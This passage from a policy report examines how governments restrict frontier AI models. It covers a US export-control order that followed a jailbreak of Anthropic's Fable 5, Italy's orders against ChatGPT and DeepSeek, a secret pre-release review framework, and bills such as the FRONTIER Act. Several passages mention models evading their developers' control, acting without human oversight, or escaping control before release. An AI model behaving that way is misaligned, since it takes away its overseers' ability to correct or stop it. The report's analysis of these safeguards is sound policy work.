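Anthropic also had no quick way to appeal to anyone independent. The export regulations let companies appeal many BIS decisions, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the bureau, and that official's boss had signed the letter. Courts have little power to review export controls.

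### Italy's published orders

Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, has restricted two well-known chatbots by orders that anyone can read. It issued the first on 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug in ChatGPT had exposed some users' data. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) quotes the measure as an "immediate temporary limitation". The Garante barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy and set out its grounds:

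- OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data.
- It had no evident legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI didn't check whether users were old enough.

OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante issued a second order setting conditions for lifting the ban. One was an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, according to the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma's *Sentenza* (2026), a Rome court's judgment in a later case. OpenAI promised to make its privacy policy more visible and to give EU citizens a form for keeping their data out of training (IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*). The service returned at the end of April.

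ChatGPT was therefore unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, longer than Fable 5 was offline. Publishing the reasons didn't shorten the dispute, but it let other developers compare their services with the list and let the Garante hold OpenAI to it. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), partly because it thought the company had failed to run the required campaign. Anthropic's June commitments include no such penalty.

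The Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, ruling that the Garante should have handed the case to its Irish counterpart. Under EU privacy law, the authority in the country where a company has its European base takes the lead, and Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. According to PPC Land, the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, and it wasn't asked to rule on the 2023 ban. Publishing reasons makes it much easier to check whether a decision is lawful, but doesn't guarantee that it is.

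The Garante's openness also has limits. After the court suspended the fine in March 2025, the Garante removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The Garante issued its second order on 30 January 2025, against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek. Two days earlier, it had asked them what data they collected, where they stored it and on what legal basis. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient, immediately barred them from processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation. No court seems to have ruled on the order. The order could affect only DeepSeek's own service, since anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights and run them.

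The Garante's orders were easier to publish than Commerce's June order, because describing a missing privacy notice does not help anyone carry out an attack. But most of what the Garante published involved no technical secrets: the company's name, the legal basis, the fault and, in OpenAI's case, the conditions for restoring service. Commerce could have published the same kinds of information.

### The review system that followed

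President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before Lutnick's letter. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that its Section 3 told agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' cyber abilities. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model. "Trusted partners" would then get it before the general public.

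The White House finished the framework at the start of August but didn't release it. An official told Axios that the framework being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Most of what outsiders know comes from press reports collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). According to these reports, the framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define "advanced" or the threat. Officials from several parts of the administration jointly review the models. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, restricts its own employees' access and logs every use.

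The framework excludes open models, even though nobody can withdraw them after release. The exclusion may be realistic, as a voluntary American scheme can't do much about Chinese developers, but it means the review covers the models that would be easiest to correct later.

The White House did brief some companies on the framework. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants (Coleman, 2026). A smaller developer that wasn't invited has to guess whether its next model is covered. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

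### Is it a licence?

On paper, the United States has no licensing system that forbids companies to release AI products without permission. The June executive order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary in form".

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's control over model releases works like licensing in practice. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company was working with the government towards general availability. On 8 July Axios reported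 that the administration had approved the wider release, and OpenAI made the model public the next day. The centre-left think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to a president having this power alone and in secret. For example, officials could name one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's.

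One way to test whether a scheme is voluntary is to look at what happens to a company that declines. According to one official, the administration asked Anthropic to pause its June launch, and the company went ahead. Three days after the launch, it was under an export control order. The jailbreak could plausibly explain the order on its own, so the episode doesn't prove that officials punished a refusal. But other developers can't be sure that they didn't, and a cautious one will treat the next request as a condition of release. "Licensing" is therefore a fair description of the scheme's practical effect, though probably not of the law.

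A company that is refused a formal licence normally gets a decision it can appeal, but if officials merely ask a developer to wait, there may be no decision to appeal.

### The lawsuit for disclosure

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four government bodies for the framework's text, the names of its participants and its legal authority. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which AI companies and the government share information on software flaws. It filed the requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles people to government records unless an exemption applies. When the agencies produced nothing, Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington.

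Protect Democracy argues that secret rules disable the usual checks on government, because Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, courts can't review an action they can't identify, and excluded companies can't find out why they were excluded. It says it isn't seeking the classified benchmarks.

In September the two sides reached an agreement on the request. On 30 October the government nevertheless refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it found, which comes to 30 records and 60 pages:

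| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, and confidential advice within government |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority | 7 pages | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and commercial confidentiality |

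The third refusal is the easiest to defend. Spies could pick targets from a list of everyone with early access to a powerful hacking model, and that list comes partly from companies' customer lists. The government could still publish how it chooses partners.

Withholding the framework is harder to justify. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but the official who spoke to Axios in August treated the framework as unclassified. The official may have been careless, or someone may have classified the document later. The Act allows a judge to look into this by reading the seven pages in private.

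The refusal to disclose the legal authority is the least convincing. Lawyers' advice to the President can be confidential, but naming the statute that gives the government its power can't help an attacker. The public has even more reason to know if no statute gives it that power.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal as of 6 November, and none seems to have come since. The government has a reasonable chance of winning at least in part. FOIA Advisor, which follows such cases, describes one where a court let BIS withhold proposals to add foreign companies to its export blacklist, because disclosure could reveal intelligence targets and enforcement priorities.

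Even a victory would come too late to help with an emergency order. The government-wide backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. The June order lasted 18 days. Officials need to publish their reasons without waiting for someone to sue.

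### Requests that leave no order to challenge

In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secret. The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it. It had made the request weeks earlier, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

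VandeHei (2026) gives a similar account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China might steal the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. However, Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed the reports.

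This case concerns research, not a model in public use, so no customers lost anything. If the NSA did make the request, it had a good reason to do so quietly, because other governments can learn where to look just from hearing that a weakness exists. VandeHei calls the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking".

But nobody outside can establish whether the request existed, what it covered or when it ends. A company that wanted to resist would have no document to show a judge. By contrast, officials publicly announced the measures in the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic earlier in the year, so Judge Rita Lin could compare them with the stated reason and conclude in March that they "appear designed to punish Anthropic" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

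Courts can sometimes review informal government pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors "advice" about objectionable books, because the distributors reasonably took it as a threat. An AI company could try the same argument, but it would have to prove the threat and sue an agency whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

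The practice may also extend to finished models. VandeHei writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" that the public never saw, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the June order was unusual mainly because it became public.

### Safeguards for urgent orders

The Atlantic Council proposes rules for emergency action that borrow from sanctions and foreign investment law, where Congress already requires written findings and notification. Officials would have to send their written finding of harm to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours, and the company could appeal. The order would lapse after 30 days unless there was new evidence.

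Congressional committees couldn't cancel an order, but their members could read its secret parts and ask questions while the answers still mattered. In June the case was over before a House committee questioned the head of BIS about it. A dated finding would also make it harder for officials to change their reasons later. The Atlantic Council thinks the 30-day limit would have kept the June order from becoming "an open-ended bargaining chip". The limit would have helped a little, because Anthropic would have known it could wait. But Lutnick lifted the controls well before the limit would have applied, and Anthropic needed a chance to contest the order much sooner.

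Under American medical device law (21 U.S.C. 360h(e)), if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm to health or death, it must order the company to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The order must offer the company an informal hearing within 10 days. If the grounds then turn out to be inadequate, the FDA must cancel the order. The agency can require a recall only after offering that hearing.

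Applied to the June case, the two sets of rules would have produced this timetable:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 12 June | Officials issue the order with a written finding |
| Sunday 14 June | Deadline for sending the finding to Congress |
| Monday 22 June | Deadline for a hearing |
| Tuesday 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls, as he actually did |
| Sunday 12 July | The order expires unless officials have new evidence |

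By 22 June officials would have had ten days to test the bypass on difficult tasks, and Anthropic could have asked for the results at a hearing. Without any, officials would have struggled to justify another week of suspension. If the results were alarming, they could have shown them to cleared staff and had a much stronger case for keeping the model offline.

The device rules would need one change. An FDA hearing takes place before an agency employee who played no part in the original decision. That may be good enough when a specialist office makes the decision. But when a cabinet secretary signs the order, everyone in the department works for the secretary, so a judge or an outside panel should conduct the hearing.

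### Is this too slow for cyber threats?

Attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, so a government that had to hold a hearing first would often act too late. Under the device law, the hearing comes after the order, and the notice to Congress can come afterwards too. Only the written finding has to come first, and it can be a page long. On 12 June, more than four hours passed between the phone call to Anthropic and the letter, so officials had time to write a finding. The Garante questioned DeepSeek, assessed its answer and issued a reasoned order within two days.

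The objection is stronger against the Atlantic Council's separate proposal that BIS should act only on a written finding from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, because testing a jailbreak properly may take days. A reasonable compromise would let officials issue an interim order on their own finding and require a CAISI finding before the hearing.

Publishing reasons too early could also do harm. If the government announces that a model has a serious flaw, people will look for it, and some may find it in other companies' models. Officials can delay publication until the developer has a repair, but with a final deadline so that a slow repair doesn't keep the reasons secret forever. In the meantime, they can give the details to the company, the reviewers and the committees.

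A more serious problem is that strict rules for formal orders make informal requests more attractive. An official who faces a written finding, a hearing and questions from Congress may prefer to phone the company and hint at the consequences of refusing. The FDA rarely has to order a device recall, because companies usually recall faulty products themselves, often after talking to the agency, but it publishes those voluntary recalls too. AI officials could likewise keep a written record of every request to delay, limit or withdraw a model, send it to the committees within the same 48 hours and publish it once the danger has passed. Informal requests would still be quicker than orders, but officials could no longer use them to avoid explaining a decision.

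## How laws and bills build these tests into a blocking power

Officials will reliably follow rules like these only if a law requires it. The European Commission has had enforceable powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The United States had no law written for the purpose when Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June. By early December, members of Congress had drafted several bills but passed none. Most would give the power to the commerce secretary. They differ on what the secretary must prove, how soon a court can check it, and whether it matters that attackers could get the same help from another model.

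### Europe's path from warning to recall

Articles 90 to 94 of the AI Act set out the steps from a warning to a possible recall. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and it must give its reasons. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate such a risk, or when the company's documents are not enough to establish whether it is complying with the Act. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

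A company that found a jailbreak in a rival's model could therefore report it to the panel, whereas Amazon's chief executive took his report to a cabinet secretary. The panel's experts would have to explain in writing what the jailbreak does and why it matters before issuing an alert. But the Commission can also begin an evaluation without an alert.

Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" that a company add safeguards to a model, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a company that refuses. The article explicitly requires a "serious and substantiated concern" only for new safeguards, so it seems to require more evidence for this mild measure than for withdrawal or recall. The EU's general duty to act proportionately should prevent the worst results, since a court would be unlikely to accept a recall based on evidence too weak to justify a filter.

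Article 94 gives companies the procedural rights in the EU's product safety regulation. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Normally it must give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The company can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The articles set no expiry date, so a restriction could last indefinitely unless the company persuades the Commission to lift it or wins in court.

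The EU's power also covers more kinds of harm than American bills do. CSIS finds that the state bills it examined define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm.

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. A company therefore can't escape the Commission's power by showing that its rivals' models are just as capable, because matching the most advanced models is what brings a model under that power. These articles don't require the Commission to consider whether attackers would switch to another model.

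So far the Commission seems to have only requested information, without restricting any general-purpose model.

### An emergency power with deadlines

The most detailed American text grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but found a large gap. Independent auditors could judge a company's safeguards inadequate, but the draft didn't clearly require anyone to act on that finding.

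The sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the relevant parts, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced them as a separate bill on 23 July. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must do so in one of three ways:

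- It helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and this help "is not publicly available".
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is years away, so the secretary could use emergency powers against dangers that leave plenty of time for a hearing. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

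The secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the secretary must explain why in writing. The bill doesn't say how long the notice must be, so officials could argue that the 90 minutes they gave Anthropic would have been enough. Congress gets a copy of the order within three days.

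A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the company asks for a hearing within ten days, the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The secretary must give the company all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. That is much more than Anthropic got in June, though the secretary chooses the hearing officer. A final order needs a full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a new finding based on current facts.

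Companies could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside as arbitrary, a kind of review that export control law doesn't allow. But no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. A company that accepted the law as constitutional but thought officials were using it to punish the company for its opinions might therefore have to wait for a final order before going to court.

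These deadlines are too long for a dispute like the one in June. If Lutnick had used this procedure on 12 June and Anthropic had asked for a hearing the same day, the department would have had until 12 July to decide, but he lifted the actual controls on 30 June. The models could have gone offline and come back before any hearing took place or any judge looked at the evidence.

The bill is better on proportionality. An order can apply to particular users, purposes or ways of reaching a model, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. Lutnick could have restricted Fable 5's answers to coding requests until Anthropic installed a new classifier. The secretary doesn't have to choose the mildest measure at the start, but must lift any part of an order that can be lifted without bringing back the catastrophic risk. In effect, this applies a necessity test after the order is issued. The order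 must also state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the risk.

Officials also couldn't easily avoid the procedure when acting on an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model for that reason. The clause covers the President and any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which could include a threatening phone call. But officials could avoid it by giving a different reason. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in his letter, and a future secretary could call that the real concern and use export controls again.

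Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that companies would also have to be technically able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. That requirement would be useful whoever gives the orders, because a company that can slow a model down or suspend part of it may not need to shut it off completely.

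### Whether help from other models counts

Suppose Fable 5 gives an attacker the same help as Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Two clauses in the July text of the FRONTIER Act are relevant to this case, and they are hard to reconcile.

The bill covers help with weapons only if that help isn't publicly available. Kimi K2.7 is public, so Anthropic could argue that identical help from Fable 5 doesn't count. But another clause excludes information from the definition only if people can get it in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer could therefore cite a textbook in its defense, but apparently not a rival's model.

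A court would probably give weight to this second clause, because it suggests that the drafters considered other models and decided that developers shouldn't be able to rely on them. That choice makes sense because companies would otherwise gain by being second to release a dangerous ability.

The drawback is that the clause could let the secretary withdraw one of several equivalent models without protecting anyone. The bill doesn't require the secretary to treat similar models alike or to estimate how many attackers would switch to another model. A company could still argue in court that an order is arbitrary if it ignores a downloadable equivalent, but only once the order is final. It would be better to keep the clause and separately require the secretary to explain what an order would achieve, given the substitutes.

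An order under the bill automatically covers modified versions of the restricted model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would stop a company from evading the order by renaming the model or distilling it into a new one. It would do little to stop a foreign laboratory from doing the same, because the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

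### Making the government go to court

Anthropic would like the government to have a blocking power, but with more checks. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company argues that officials should be able to block dangerous models, with more authority than current law or the existing bills gave them. The full proposal is its Advanced AI Framework, in which Anthropic (2026) suggests limiting the responsible agency to four violations:

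- The company hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- Its outside evaluator wasn't independent or qualified.
- The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
- The company's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, with their safeguards on, pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could seek fines or stop the company from releasing more models until it corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists several optional safeguards against abuse. One would require the agency to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself. Another would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. In an emergency, the agency could act first, but its measures would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

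This approach works well when a company skips its tests, but much less well when someone finds a flaw just after a launch. Amazon's report would not have counted as an independent evaluation, since Amazon had a large financial interest in Anthropic. The framework requires risk reports only every six months and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. If the agency couldn't rely on its own judgement, it would have to wait for an evaluator to test the jailbreak and confirm the danger. The agency could solve this by keeping an evaluator on call who can produce a finding within days.

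The framework has the clearest rule on equal treatment in any of these texts. The agency should hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards", and shouldn't favour or penalise a developer for unrelated reasons. Had it applied in June, the rule would have required officials to explain why they took no action against OpenAI's models. But it gives no guidance for cases where the equivalent is an open model from abroad.

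In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they evaluate. They would have to report any such risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The Next Web reports that the government would then have to prove the risk in court to block the model.

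Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and may make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. That is plausible, because Commerce can currently take a model offline within hours by sending a letter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that the draft would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, so other agencies couldn't fill the gap. In Anthropic's defence, today's power rests on an interpretation of export law that no court has tested. A slower power with a firm legal basis may last longer, but it might not work quickly enough in an emergency.

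The draft only partly matches Anthropic's framework, although Anthropic said it represented the framework's proposals. The framework lists court enforcement as one of several options, while the draft makes it compulsory. The framework also opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. The draft would override some state laws, though Anthropic told The Next Web that this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

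### Approval before release

Other proposals would make the government check a model before its public release. Sexton argues for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first. Under this proposal, any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible, and evaluations would continue after release. Sexton criticises the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether a model is safe enough.

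Vetting a model before launch could prevent some withdrawals by letting the developer fix flaws before any customer depends on it. But vetting can't replace a power to restrict deployed models, because some flaws come to light only after launch, as Fable 5's did. The test results would still help evaluators judge a later jailbreak quickly.

The MONITOR Act, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff, is one of two recent bills that go further than the FRONTIER Act. It would require approval for every advanced model before release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A company refused approval would at least have a decision to challenge.

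The other is the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before even the companies' own staff could use them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also provide emergency authority for a "serious and immediate danger", with due process for companies, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

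The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues say is very slow for AI. During those 18 months, the secretary could halt models without the standards and embedded evaluators meant to guide the decision, which would recreate some of the conditions of June. Bullock argues that the government can't build this expertise in days or even months, so it should start well before the expertise is needed. That is a good reason to fund the evaluators first, or at least to keep emergency orders very short until the evaluators are ready.

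The table compares the main texts.

| Text | What triggers a restriction | Who decides | Possible measures | What the company can do | Role of other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A systemic risk or a breach of the Act | European Commission | New safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Respond first, except in emergencies; go to the General Court | Help determine which models the power covers |
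| FRONTIER Act, July text | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | Full or partial suspension for 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Ask for a hearing; go to court after a final order | Apparently no defence |
| Anthropic's framework | One of four listed violations | A court, if lawmakers choose that option | Fines, a bar on new models or limits on deployed ones | Fast court review | Same standards for equally capable models |
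| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A court, at the government's request | Blocking release or use | Contest the evidence in court | No comparison reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Unacceptable danger, or an emergency | Commerce secretary | Blocking release or an emergency halt | Due process, according to its sponsors | No comparison reported |
| Third Way's proposal | Failing a mandatory review | A government agency or licensed auditors | Temporary block on release | No appeal set out | Equal treatment as a general principle |

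### What states and voluntary promises add

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. CSIS notes that Illinois also requires outside audits, while California and New York leave them optional. These laws let a state learn that a model is dangerous and punish a company for hiding it, but not order the model offline.

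States can still use ordinary consumer, privacy and criminal law, which may be enough for some harms. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models, but left general laws and rules protecting children in place. Under that text, a state could still have acted against a chatbot that made sexual images of minors.

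Whether Congress overrides state law matters more when the federal power is narrow. If the federal government can act only against mass-casualty risks and the states can't act at all, nobody has a clear power over less severe dangers. The three main bills now before Congress avoid this problem because none overrides stronger state laws. That is a big change from the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

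The administration has relied on voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters.

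These commitments are voluntary, so they give officials no new legal power to withdraw a model. But the auditors could produce better evidence than the government had in June. If an auditor reported a serious danger and the company refused to act, officials would probably have to resort to export controls, which would raise the same legal problems as before.

### Should the power be narrow or broad?

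Supporters of a narrow power worry most about favouritism. Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had capabilities similar to Fable 5's, and asks whether officials would have issued the same order after a phone call about a GPT-5.5 jailbreak. The problem is that nobody can answer this. A secretary who can act on any danger without proving it to anyone can also punish a company for its politics or help its competitors. Strict triggers make such abuse harder and protect users from honest mistakes. Anthropic has an obvious interest in strict triggers, but it has also recently experienced what happens without them.

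Supporters of a broad blocking power think officials will otherwise act too late. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. They argued that companies hadn't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers knew enough about what the models could do. If they are right, officials may not see a danger clearly until it is close, and a law that requires proof of imminent catastrophe could leave officials very little time to act.

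The thresholds also exclude some very serious harm. Suppose a jailbreak helps criminals carry out 100 ransomware attacks that each cause $20 million of damage. The total damage is $2 billion, but the attacks wouldn't meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion per incident. An attack on a hospital that killed ten people wouldn't meet the casualty threshold either. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that companies would have to report many incidents that caused no harm, while the government could act only on large ones.

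A blocking power can be narrow in some ways and broad in others, because lawmakers can decide separately which harms count, how quickly officials can act, how long an order lasts and who checks it. A secretary who wants to punish a company would benefit most from a long period without review and from not having to explain why similar models stay online. Being allowed to count the combined damage of many attacks would help such a secretary much less, because somebody would still have to show that actual attacks had caused damage.

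The FRONTIER Act's July text therefore seems to set the threshold for harm too high and the time limits too loosely. A better version would add up the harm from related incidents, let the secretary act at once and require a judge to review the evidence within about ten days. Anthropic's idea of emergency measures that end unless a court upholds them is similar. A judge would need technical help to decide so quickly, but could rule on a narrow question, such as whether a second team had repeated the jailbreak and found that it gave attackers something new.

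Some limits on the kinds of harm that can trigger a blocking power are still sensible. The EU's wider definition lets the Commission act on violations of rights. This covers serious abuses, but it requires much more political judgement than counting deaths or damage. An American president with the same power could use it against a chatbot whose answers about politics he disliked. Lawmakers who want to address violations of rights would do better to write separate rules than to include them in an emergency power.

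### What could pass

The original FRONTIER Act went to committee as H.R. 9925 in July with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan has since revised it. The new version still has no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte hasn't formally joined it, though he and Trahan are still talking. In early December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three main bills with support from both parties, but it had one Republican sponsor and was still a discussion draft.

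For a time, a Senate bill looked more promising. In September, Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Sources described it as the only viable option before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Negotiators wanted the bill to let the federal government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They also discussed a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

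A duty of care would require the company to show that it had been careful, which is easier for officials than proving that a disaster is imminent. But Cruz described the bill as dealing with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, and a text limited to those might not have covered a cyber jailbreak like the one in June. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Hashim and colleagues didn't count the bill among the three serious ones in December.

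Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majorities make a strong bill more likely, but it would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. His signature could be hardest to get for a clause like the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule, which would bind the President and would have made the June order much harder to issue.
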